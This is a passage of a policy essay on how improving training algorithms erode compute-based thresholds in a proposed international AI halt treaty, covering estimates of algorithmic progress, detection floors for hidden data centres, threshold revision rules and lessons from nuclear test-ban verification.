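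The true uncertainty is probably wider. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal post by a researcher who worked on some of these estimates, puts the same study's range at 1.5 to 64 after an update to its data. Such formulas also tend to assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could change the results greatly in either direction, and that growth might be as much as nine times slower. At that slower rate, a *g* of 3 would be about 1.13, and the violation that needs 10,000 chips would take 19 years to shrink to 1,000.

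Newer estimates mostly use test scores instead of loss, and they tend to be higher. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, grouped models released between 2023 and 2025 by their scores on an index of ten tests, then measured how fast the least compute used to reach each score fell. The median decline was a factor of 16 a year and a weighted average was about 60, the top of the range that Barnett cites. Scher's overall guess for the following year was a factor of 20, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

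The results for individual scores ranged from a twofold gain to a 30,000-fold gain. One reader thought this spread showed that the method was unreliable, and added that newer models may have been trained specifically for the tests. Newer models also reason for longer, so they use more compute for each answer, which offsets some of the apparent saving in training compute. But the same reader used Scher's data to forecast a gain of about 13-fold for the following year. A simpler comparison also supports a high figure. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months, with about a tenth of the training compute. That rate is equivalent to a gain of about 40-fold a year.

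Researchers can also measure progress by training old and new designs side by side. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) did this in small experiments and found that the compute saved depended on the size of the run. According to Epoch AI, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM, the older design it replaced, in runs of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a total saving of more than 20,000-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year. That is a bold extrapolation, because the largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP.

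Most of that saving came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Much of the progress that looked like a steady stream of discoveries may therefore have come from a few that became more valuable as companies trained larger models. Epoch AI's researcher thinks better data also explains a large share of the progress, and guesses that *g* is about 10 once all training is included.

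| Estimate | Performance measured by | Yearly gain (*g*) | Range given | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | loss | 2.2 | – | 2.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | loss | 3 | 1.5–64 | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | test scores | 6 | 2–50 | 15 months |
| Epoch AI researcher's guess | general capability | 10 | 2–50 | 12 months |
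| Scher's guess | test scores | 20 | 2–200 | 9 months |

### Loss, test scores and dangerous abilities

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Loss measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, while test scores also reflect post-training and the time a model spends reasoning. *What's going on with AI progress and trends*, written in May 2025, put recent progress at about 4.5 times a year on useful tasks but somewhat less than 3 times a year on loss alone.

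Loss measurements published in November 2026 suggested much faster progress. They appeared in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that AI companies should adopt loss as a shared measure. The measurements covered 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code, which had been kept out of their training. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

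*g* has not necessarily risen sevenfold, because loss also falls with more training compute, and the graph does not separate that effect from better methods. Converting loss into compute is also difficult, because the result depends on the starting loss. In the scaling law described earlier, where loss is proportional to *C*^(−0.05), a drop of 0.156 is equivalent to a 30-fold increase in compute if loss starts at 1, and an 1,800-fold increase if it starts at 0.5.

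The faster rate may not last either. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that the change coincided with a model that OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described as the product of two years of research. OpenAI had also failed to scale up its pretraining during those years. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ideas and then used computing power it already had. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) adds that OpenAI had changed how it splits text into tokens, which the graph may not correct for, and that the company admits its test sample is small.

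In the same graph, loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, likewise notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning for Anthropic's models. Treaty monitors who tracked only loss would have seen very little progress at OpenAI from 2023 to late 2025.

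Test scores sped up at a different time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in its capability index to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. But when loss began falling faster in 2026, the capability indexes stayed on trend. METR's suggested explanation, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, is that models differ in how well they use extra output. This is only a hypothesis, and a treaty body choosing between the measures in 2026 would have had little evidence to guide it.

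Some abilities may hardly improve over time when pretraining compute is held fixed. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model versions and six tests to estimate the best score achievable with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four tests, estimates from earlier models also fitted later ones well. In mathematics, the best score achievable with the same compute kept rising. Scher's index may show faster progress because it includes tasks such as using software tools, which almost nobody had trained models to do two years earlier.

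None of these studies estimates *g* for a dangerous ability. Hacking probably resembles mathematics, because a computer can check whether an attack worked, so developers can train for it with reinforcement learning. If so, the compute needed for a dangerous hacking model may be falling quickly while the compute needed for a given score on other tests stays about the same.

### When a violation drops below the detection floor

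Satellites can reliably find a data centre with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents. If a violation needs exactly that many, any improvement in algorithms will bring it below that limit. Larger violations will take longer to fall below it. Under a halt, a government could match GPT-6 Astra today with 240,000 chips in four months or with 40,000 in two years. The table shows how soon 10,000 chips would be enough in each case, with the training time unchanged.

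| Violation today | *g* = 2.2 | *g* = 3 | *g* = 10 | *g* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240,000 chips for 4 months | 4 years | 2.9 years | 17 months | 13 months |
| 40,000 chips for 2 years | 21 months | 15 months | 7 months | 6 months |

If careful concealment raised the floor to 100,000 chips, the smaller programme would already be below it. The larger one would fall below it in about ten months even if *g* were only 3.

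A violator could also keep all its chips and finish sooner. If *g* is 3, the run that now takes two years on 40,000 chips will take eight months if it starts a year from now, and less than three months if it starts a year after that. Rivals that needed three months to respond would then be too late even if they discovered the run on its first day. With a 2 per cent chance of detection each month, the chance of catching the run in time would fall from 35 per cent now to about 10 per cent in a year and zero in two years.

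Running a model of a given capability also gets cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites price drops of 9 to 900 times a year, but those partly reflect cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and extra training that makes models smaller. After an adjustment for hardware, better methods improve efficiency about 3.2 times a year for open-weight models with a fixed score on a science test. At that rate, hidden chips that can run 100,000 copies of a model today could run about 320,000 copies of an equally capable model next year.

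Better chips also make a violation cheaper and let it fit into a smaller building, though they do not change how many FLOP it needs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run improvement in computing power per dollar at about 1.5 times a year. If *g* is 3, the two gains together divide the cost of a violation by 4.5 each year, so a tenfold fall takes 18 months instead of 25. Good controls on new chips would largely deny a violator the hardware gains, but most algorithmic improvements would still work on the old chips it had hidden.

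Distributed training reduces the number of chips needed in any one building, but not the total. If a programme split 40,000 chips among eight sites, each would have 5,000, below the floor from the start. Barnett suggests limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, lowering the number of chips it may contain, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data traffic. The last measure might not work against a competent government, especially one that controlled the providers.

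Other kinds of monitoring should work for longer. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to be able to track new chips and watch declared data centres even as the compute needed for a violation falls, because both methods deal with chips individually. Eventually a violation might need so few chips, and such simple ones, that a government could make them in a secret factory. But that factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied, so the search for hidden data centres would fail first.

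If algorithmic progress continued for long enough, a single H100 could train a model to match GPT-6 Astra in two years. Reaching that point would take almost ten years at a *g* of 3 and less than five at a *g* of 10. Barnett thinks compute-based controls would probably become infeasible by the time a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments that lost track of hidden chips could at least try to find them.

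### Why shared progress may leave the balance unchanged

The case for a stable threshold is much stronger when significance is relative. Suppose a cap allows both sides to train with 10^25 FLOP, and one side secretly uses 4 × 10^25. If everyone's methods then become ten times as efficient, the legal run will be worth 10^26 FLOP at today's efficiency and the secret run 4 × 10^26. The cheater still has four times as much effective compute. It still needs 10,000 chips for four months, so the monitors' task is no harder.

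Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguished two effects of better compute efficiency in a 2023 paper, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model with a given capability. The performance effect is that a developer with the same budget can train a better model. Those with the most compute will therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, and others will follow.

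*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute needed for fairly modest capabilities fell by a factor of as much as 8,000 over the period it studied. At the frontier, improvements shared by all developers were equivalent to only about 7.5 times more compute, while training compute itself grew almost 5,000 times. Small developers could match old capabilities very quickly but still needed a great deal of compute to reach new ones.

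The performance effect tends to preserve the balance between two large rival programmes. The access effect matters more if the parties also fear terrorists or small states outside the agreement. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, legal runs could match GPT-6 Astra after about 4.2 years if *g* is 3, or after two years if *g* is 10. The United States and China might still be evenly matched by then, but many other governments and companies could afford a run of that size.

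Shared progress may shift the balance even between two equal programmes. If a new method saves more compute in larger runs, it helps the cheater more than the rival. In the small experiments that compared transformers with LSTMs, the saving grew about fourfold when compute grew 30-fold. If both sides to a cap adopted a discovery that behaved the same way, a secret run with four times the legal compute would be worth about seven times as much as the legal run, measured by the compute the old methods would need.

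Secret progress is a more serious problem. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that developers' private techniques could change the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61. That is an extreme case, but even a fourfold private gain would have the same effect as secretly training with four times the compute cap. The developer could gain a six-month lead while staying within the treaty limit, and inspectors who measured its training run perfectly would find no breach.

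Relative significance does not protect a halt at all, because a halt's threshold is an absolute level of capability. A new algorithm lowers the compute needed to reach that level, even if every government has the algorithm. The permitted programmes also would not keep pace with a secret one, because MIRI would confine them to approved methods.

### How much a halt would slow progress

The published estimates of *g* come from years when companies were training ever larger models. A halt would end that growth, which might slow progress considerably. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which each new algorithm helps only developers who have enough compute to use it. In that case, if training runs stopped growing, capabilities would eventually level off, however many algorithms researchers discovered.

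Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects a much smaller effect. Davidson asks whether AI could improve itself rapidly without more chips, but the analysis also bears on a halt, which would hold compute roughly constant. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old methods would need 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports that its methods have become about three times as efficient. If the company had used the new methods with only 10^25 FLOP, the old methods might have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result. That is a gain of 2.5 times, so on these numbers fixed compute barely slows progress.

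Companies have not published the data needed to check this. Davidson's argument also concerns how much a newly discovered method is worth at constant scale, but a halt might prevent researchers from discovering it. Epoch AI's researcher notes that training models to reason would probably have been a waste of time when the best model was GPT-2. A hidden laboratory with only small models might overlook the next such idea, though it could still try new kinds of post-training on existing large models.

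Researchers would also adapt to having less compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that they might focus on getting more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Better training data might help too. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute.

The best estimate of *g* for a halt therefore depends on what the violator wants to achieve. A violator trying to match GPT-6 Astra could train on answers from existing models and would know that the goal was achievable. Scher's high estimates include both advantages. A violator trying to surpass every existing model would have no better model to learn from and no proof that its approach could work. The lower estimates are probably a better guide to how quickly superintelligence would come within its reach, although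 nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take.

The MIRI researcher's guess about removing the 500 most important researchers suggests roughly how much a slowdown would help. If a halt also reduced the growth rate to a third, a *g* of 3 would become about 1.4, and a *g* of 10 about 2.2. The programme with 40,000 chips would then take 3.8 years instead of 15 months to fall below the detection floor if *g* had been 3, and 22 months instead of seven if it had been 10. The parties would have much more time, but the threshold would still be falling.

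### When AI does the research

A ban on human research would slow progress much less if AI systems could take over the work. Barnett points out that this would only require running the systems, so monitors would have no new training run to detect.

The best evidence that AI is already starting to speed up algorithmic progress is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's help with research. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress everywhere, a *g* of 3 would become 9. In one of METR's *Notes*, from July 2026, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. He based this on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI.

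Others doubt that AI's help explains the speedup. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress also doubled in pace in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. Large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later, might explain both that doubling and Anthropic's in late 2025. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a sudden jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fitted quite well. That speedup would raise a *g* of 3 to about 6 instead of 9.

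The dispute over what caused the speedup matters for a halt. If the cause was large-scale reinforcement learning, strict limits on post-training would largely end the speedup, but if it was AI helping with research, a hidden laboratory could keep much of the benefit by running existing models. METR's judgement deserves more weight than a redrawn graph because METR saw internal data, but it could not publish that data, so outsiders cannot check the judgement.

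AI could speed up research considerably just by writing code and running experiments for human researchers. To fully offset a halt that cut progress to a third, it would have to triple the pace. Cotra tentatively estimates that doubling the pace takes about ten times as much effective labour, so tripling it would take nearly 40 times as much. A hidden laboratory with 100 researchers and 100,000 copies of a model would have far more labour than that if each copy were as good as a person. That is doubtful, since models have designed tests of AI ability for METR's staff, who judged none of the tests useful. Running so many copies would also leave the laboratory very few chips for experiments.

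Monitors would have trouble telling whether the copies were getting better at research. They could estimate how many chips a laboratory had hidden, but a new algorithm might show no outward sign until someone trained a model with it.

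## How an agreement could set and revise the threshold

A training limit that is safe when governments sign an agreement may be unsafe three years later, because better methods keep lowering the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Negotiators can start with a very low limit, include a way to revise it, or try to slow the research that makes it less effective. Scher and colleagues combine these approaches in their draft treaty, so its text is useful for judging how well they would work.

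### Safety margins and automatic cuts

The safety margin is the significance threshold divided by the treaty limit. If a significant violation would take 10^27 FLOP and the limit is 10^24, the margin is 1,000.

Better methods use up this margin. Suppose it starts at *M*, methods become *g* times as efficient each year, and the treaty divides its own limit by *r* each year. After *t* years the margin is

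*M* × (*r*/*g*)^*t*.

The table shows how long it takes to fall to 1, when a legal run could be as dangerous as a significant violation.

| Starting margin | *g* | Limit never changes | Limit cut threefold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 6.3 years | never |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3 years | 5.7 years |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.3 years | 3.6 years |
| 10 | 3 | 2.1 years | never |
| 10 | 10 | 1 year | 1.9 years |
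| 10 | 20 | 9 months | 15 months |

A margin of 1,000 lasts only three times as long as a margin of ten. Each tenfold reduction in the limit adds the same amount of time, about two years if *g* is 3, but also forbids more models that are useful. Scher and colleagues point out that governments have accepted limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

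Automatic cuts to the threshold have a political advantage, because a government that opposes a cut has to persuade the others to stop it. But negotiators would have to guess the pace of progress in advance, and the cuts would soon affect ordinary computing. A limit that started at 10^24 FLOP and fell threefold each year would reach 10^22 in just over four years. If the 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters fell at the same rate, it would drop below a single H100 in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues, whose draft contains no automatic cuts, expect that only a draconian monitoring system could survive more than a few years of such progress.

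### Who could change the limit

Under the draft, an Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work and propose changes, and either government could veto its decisions. If waiting would be a security risk, the body's Director-General could immediately change the training limits, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of forbidden research. An emergency change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

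Suppose researchers discover a method that saves as much compute as the transformer did, a factor of 7.2. The Director-General cuts the limit from 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP the same day. The United States agrees, but China thinks the evidence is weak, so the limit returns to 10^24 after 30 days. A legal run can now achieve what used to take 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If a dangerous run needed 1,000 times the limit before the discovery, it still needs about 140 times the limit, and the two governments have time to argue, but if it needed only five times the limit, their disagreement has made dangerous runs legal.

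Scher and colleagues value the consensus rule because it makes the treaty hard to weaken. It also makes the treaty hard to tighten, and an unchanged limit gets looser every year if methods are improving. Negotiators could reverse the default, so that an emergency cut stayed in force until both governments voted to end it. That would suit a treaty meant to prevent human extinction. However, a Director-General whom one government no longer trusted could then restrict that country's AI industry for years, because the term is four years and early dismissal would apparently need both governments' consent.

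The draft also requires a review conference every three years. In that time, the compute needed for a given result would fall 27-fold if *g* were 3 and a thousandfold if it were 10, enough to use up the whole margin. Scher and colleagues accept that the interval may need to be shorter. Between conferences, the technical body could test newly trained legal models to see what a given amount of compute now achieves. It would also watch for new ways of prompting old models, which might make them more capable without further training.

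If Anyone Builds It, the website of the 2025 book whose argument Scher and colleagues start from, has a somewhat looser version of the treaty. Scher and colleagues require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for each medium-sized run. The website's version lets the developer go ahead if inspectors do not respond within 30 days, although inspectors can extend the deadline repeatedly. It also lets the council allow exceptions to the limits by a two-thirds vote, whereas Scher and colleagues let either government veto them. A two-thirds vote would stop one member of a larger council from blocking every exception, but neither the United States nor China seems likely to let smaller countries outvote it on this.

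A dispute about a violation could be more dangerous than a dispute about the limit. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, an accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The accuser can then request a challenge inspection, but the council must approve it by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The accuser could still impose sanctions. If those failed, or if there was no time for them, the draft would allow "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and military strikes. Barring the accused government from voting on its own inspection would give the accuser a better option than sanctions or Protective Actions.

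### Revision clauses in Europe and the United States

Domestic compute rules offer some evidence of how revision works in practice. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the European threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance because algorithms have improved. It does so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. This procedure is much easier than the draft treaty's, because nobody has to vote in favour.

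Still, the Commission has been slow to use it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), based on a leaked note, listed a review of the compute threshold among that year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the version of the law dated 27 July.

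California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definition of a frontier model, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), but only the legislature can change it. The federal threshold was easier to create and abolish. President Biden set it at 10^26 operations by executive order in 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on taking office, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

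Regulators tend to raise their thresholds. Erben and colleagues want the European threshold to rise so that it keeps picking out the leading models, and would lower it only as a last resort. A halt would need its threshold to fall as methods improve, because its purpose is to keep every new model below a fixed level of danger.

Erben and colleagues considered linking the European threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. Based on GPT-6 Astra's training run, the threshold would be about 10^26 FLOP. This rule needs no committee, but developers could influence it by choosing what to disclose, and it might not account for improvements in algorithms. During a halt, the threshold would not change, because the largest known run would stay the same. Regular reviews allow time for consultation, but developers can plan around the review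 dates. Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer a permanent expert body that can act at any time, even though it would need skilled staff and give developers less warning. They suggest regulators could combine any of these systems with emergency powers and a minimum period between ordinary changes.

No international body has such powers over AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway are leading a call for a global body that would monitor AI safety. Another 20 countries have signed the call, and the EU supports it. The US government opposes international regulation of AI, so a body that could limit American training runs is much further off.

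### Slowing the fall of the threshold

The parties could try to stop methods from improving, so that they would not have to keep lowering the limit. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on more efficient training, on training methods that could evade monitoring, on alternatives to machine learning and on better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Inspectors would check medium-sized runs against the list of approved methods, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

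If these restrictions cut the rate of progress to a third, any safety margin would last three times as long. With a fixed limit, a margin of 1,000 would last 19 years instead of 6.3 if *g* was 3 before the restrictions, and 9 years instead of 3 if it was 10.

Controls on AI research would seriously restrict scientific freedom. Scher and colleagues cite an American precedent, the "born secret" rule of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default even if a private citizen discovers it. Courts have not settled whether the rule is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a publication that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb. AI research would be harder to contain than weapons research was in 1946, since thousands of people in private companies already know how to do it.

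The approved list could also lead the technical body to underestimate progress. The body would learn about progress partly by testing declared models, which would use only old methods. A hidden laboratory could be far ahead of those models while the body concluded that the limit was still safe.

Gathering chips into monitored sites would make the threshold easier to enforce. The draft gives parties 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites. They would then update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. If inspectors also tracked all new chips from the factory, the hidden stock could only shrink. Suppose that 30 per cent of hidden chips fail each year, and that research restrictions have reduced *g* from 3 to 1.44. The surviving chips could then do

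0.7 × 1.44 ≈ 1.01

times as much as the year before, so the danger from hidden chips would stay about the same. With *g* still at 3, it would double every year. The failure rate is invented, but the example shows why Scher and colleagues want both measures. Neither would be likely to hold the danger steady alone.

Collecting the chips does not prevent an open breakout, because a government could expel the inspectors and start training. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people could then no longer use existing models for ordinary work. Their draft would instead let the council limit annual chip production. Declared sites would also be easier to watch and, if necessary, attack, so a government may not want to give its main rival a list of them.

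States could also use the 120-day period to hide chips. If they had to declare clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next 30, inspectors could start with the most dangerous ones. Scher and colleagues worry that staging the process this way might give states more chances to set up secret sites.

### Using several indicators

A limit on training compute misses many of the ways to improve a finished model. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, many of these techniques improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improve it more than a twentyfold increase would. A twentyfold gain would reduce a thousandfold margin to fiftyfold and more than use up a tenfold margin. The article therefore treats a compute threshold as a filter to identify models that need closer examination.

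European law sets a compute threshold but also lets the Commission classify a smaller model as a systemic risk because of what the model can do. Biden's executive order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, since such models might be dangerous at a much smaller size. A treaty could combine compute with test results, unexplained chip use and signs of unapproved methods.

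More indicators would produce more false alarms. If each of five independent indicators wrongly suggested a violation in 5 per cent of years, at least one would do so in about 23 per cent of years. The parties could agree that one warning justifies questions or an inspection, but that they would need several before treating a violation as proven. Even so, a government looking for a reason to accuse its rival, or to excuse an ally, would have more evidence to choose from.

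### Three inspections or seven

Better measurements would still not settle how much risk the parties should accept. Daley makes this argument with an example from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would provide reassurance, but also opportunities to spy. The governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

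In Daley's account, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. Experts could not have settled the matter, as an invented example shows. Suppose that seismographs record 50 ambiguous tremors in a year, that ten of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random. The chance of finding at least one test is 50 per cent with three inspections and 81 per cent with seven. If only one tremor is a test, the chances fall to 6 and 14 per cent. A seismologist could calculate these figures but could not tell from them whether a 50 per cent chance of exposure would deter Moscow, or whether one secret test would matter.

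Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. Technical evidence rules out some positions, because instruments have limits and evasion is difficult and risky, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. They can also exploit real uncertainty. For example, a country could in principle muffle a nuclear test by conducting it in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban could assume the conditions in which this would work best, while supporters could stress the difficulty and the consequences of getting caught.

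The same could easily happen with AI. A politician who opposed a treaty could cite a *g* of 20, at which a margin of 1,000 lasts little more than two years, while a supporter could cite a *g* of 2.2, at which it lasts almost nine. Both could do so honestly, because both figures come from serious research.

Daley also describes a feedback loop between intrusion and doubt. A government that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see. The other side then becomes less sure that the government is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of espionage. AI could make this worse, because software that finds violations in data-centre records may also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. Governments would also have to worry about what future software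 might extract from records inspectors had kept.

Lowering a treaty limit could strengthen this loop, since inspectors would need to look for smaller programmes in more places. A large safety margin could weaken the loop, but only if politicians accept that monitors may miss small breaches.

The loop can be avoided. The Americans and Soviets accepted inspections under the INF Treaty, and direct measurements at the Soviet test site in 1988 ended a long argument about the size of Soviet tests. Data centres are harder to open to inspectors than missile bases, because the same chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and permitted research. Daley suggests designing monitoring to reveal as little as possible beyond compliance and letting the inspected country check what the monitors have collected, but nobody has shown that this would work against a capable state.

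Daley also wants the parties to test monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions become fixed. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, and negotiators later wrote the group's methods into the 1996 test-ban treaty. That took two decades, and governments negotiating an AI agreement would need results much sooner.

### Whether a flexible threshold would excuse cheating

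Adelman and other critics objected to tolerating small breaches even when the nuclear threshold was fairly stable. They would have more reason to object to a threshold that officials can revise. A government that wanted to preserve a treaty, perhaps because a trade deal depended on it, could discover a forbidden training run and then decide that runs of that size were no longer militarily significant.

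Scher and colleagues' draft lets the Director-General exempt activities considered safe, including medical technology and self-driving vehicles, from the limit of 10^24 FLOP. Such exemptions are sensible, but if the Director-General could grant one after a training run had started, a laboratory caught above the limit could claim to have been working on medicine all along, and an exemption might then make the run legal.

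A rigid threshold can also become too lenient. If a treaty defined a significant violation as a secret training run of at least 10^27 FLOP, and training methods then became ten times as efficient, a secret run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would be dangerous but still count as minor under the treaty.

The parties could avoid much of this by applying every change only to future runs and requiring an explanation for any run above the limit, however small the excess. Daley proposes that they agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on graduated penalties for it, such as closer inspection or the loss of market access. This makes a breach harder to excuse, but it commits governments to act on evidence they have not yet seen. Mild first penalties would do less harm if imposed by mistake.

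### Whether to publish the threshold

A government might treat a published significance threshold as permission to cheat below it. If the parties would respond forcefully only to 10,000 hidden chips, a government could hide 9,000. By definition, a violation below the threshold should do little harm, and nuclear inspectors accept a similar risk. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes the approximate amount of plutonium from which a country might make a bomb, which is eight kilograms.

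That amount stays the same from year to year, but the AI threshold keeps falling. A hidden programme with half the compute needed for a significant violation could reach the threshold just by waiting, without adding a chip. This would take about seven and a half months if *g* were 3, and under four months if *g* were 10. The parties would therefore have to publish a figure well below their real estimate or revise it often.

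Keeping the figure secret would also prevent legislators from judging whether the monitoring was good enough, and officials could quietly change the figure to avoid a confrontation. Sharing it only among the parties would not help, because in a treaty between the United States and China, each would be giving the figure to the country it most fears will cheat.

A cheater would probably learn more from the detection floor than from the significance threshold. If it knew monitors could not find sites with fewer than 10,000 chips, it would build sites with 5,000. Daley recommends that expert panels keep sensitive test methods secret but publish their conclusions and the range of uncertainty. Publishing these would help the public debate, but a precise range would also help a cheater choose the size of its sites.

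The parties could compromise by publishing a tripwire instead of the real threshold. They might announce that they would treat any undeclared cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents, or any refusal of an inspection, as a serious breach. Each government could keep secret its own estimate of the size at which a cluster becomes dangerous. A cheater would then know what was certain to provoke a response, but not how much larger a cluster its rivals thought they could safely fail to detect.
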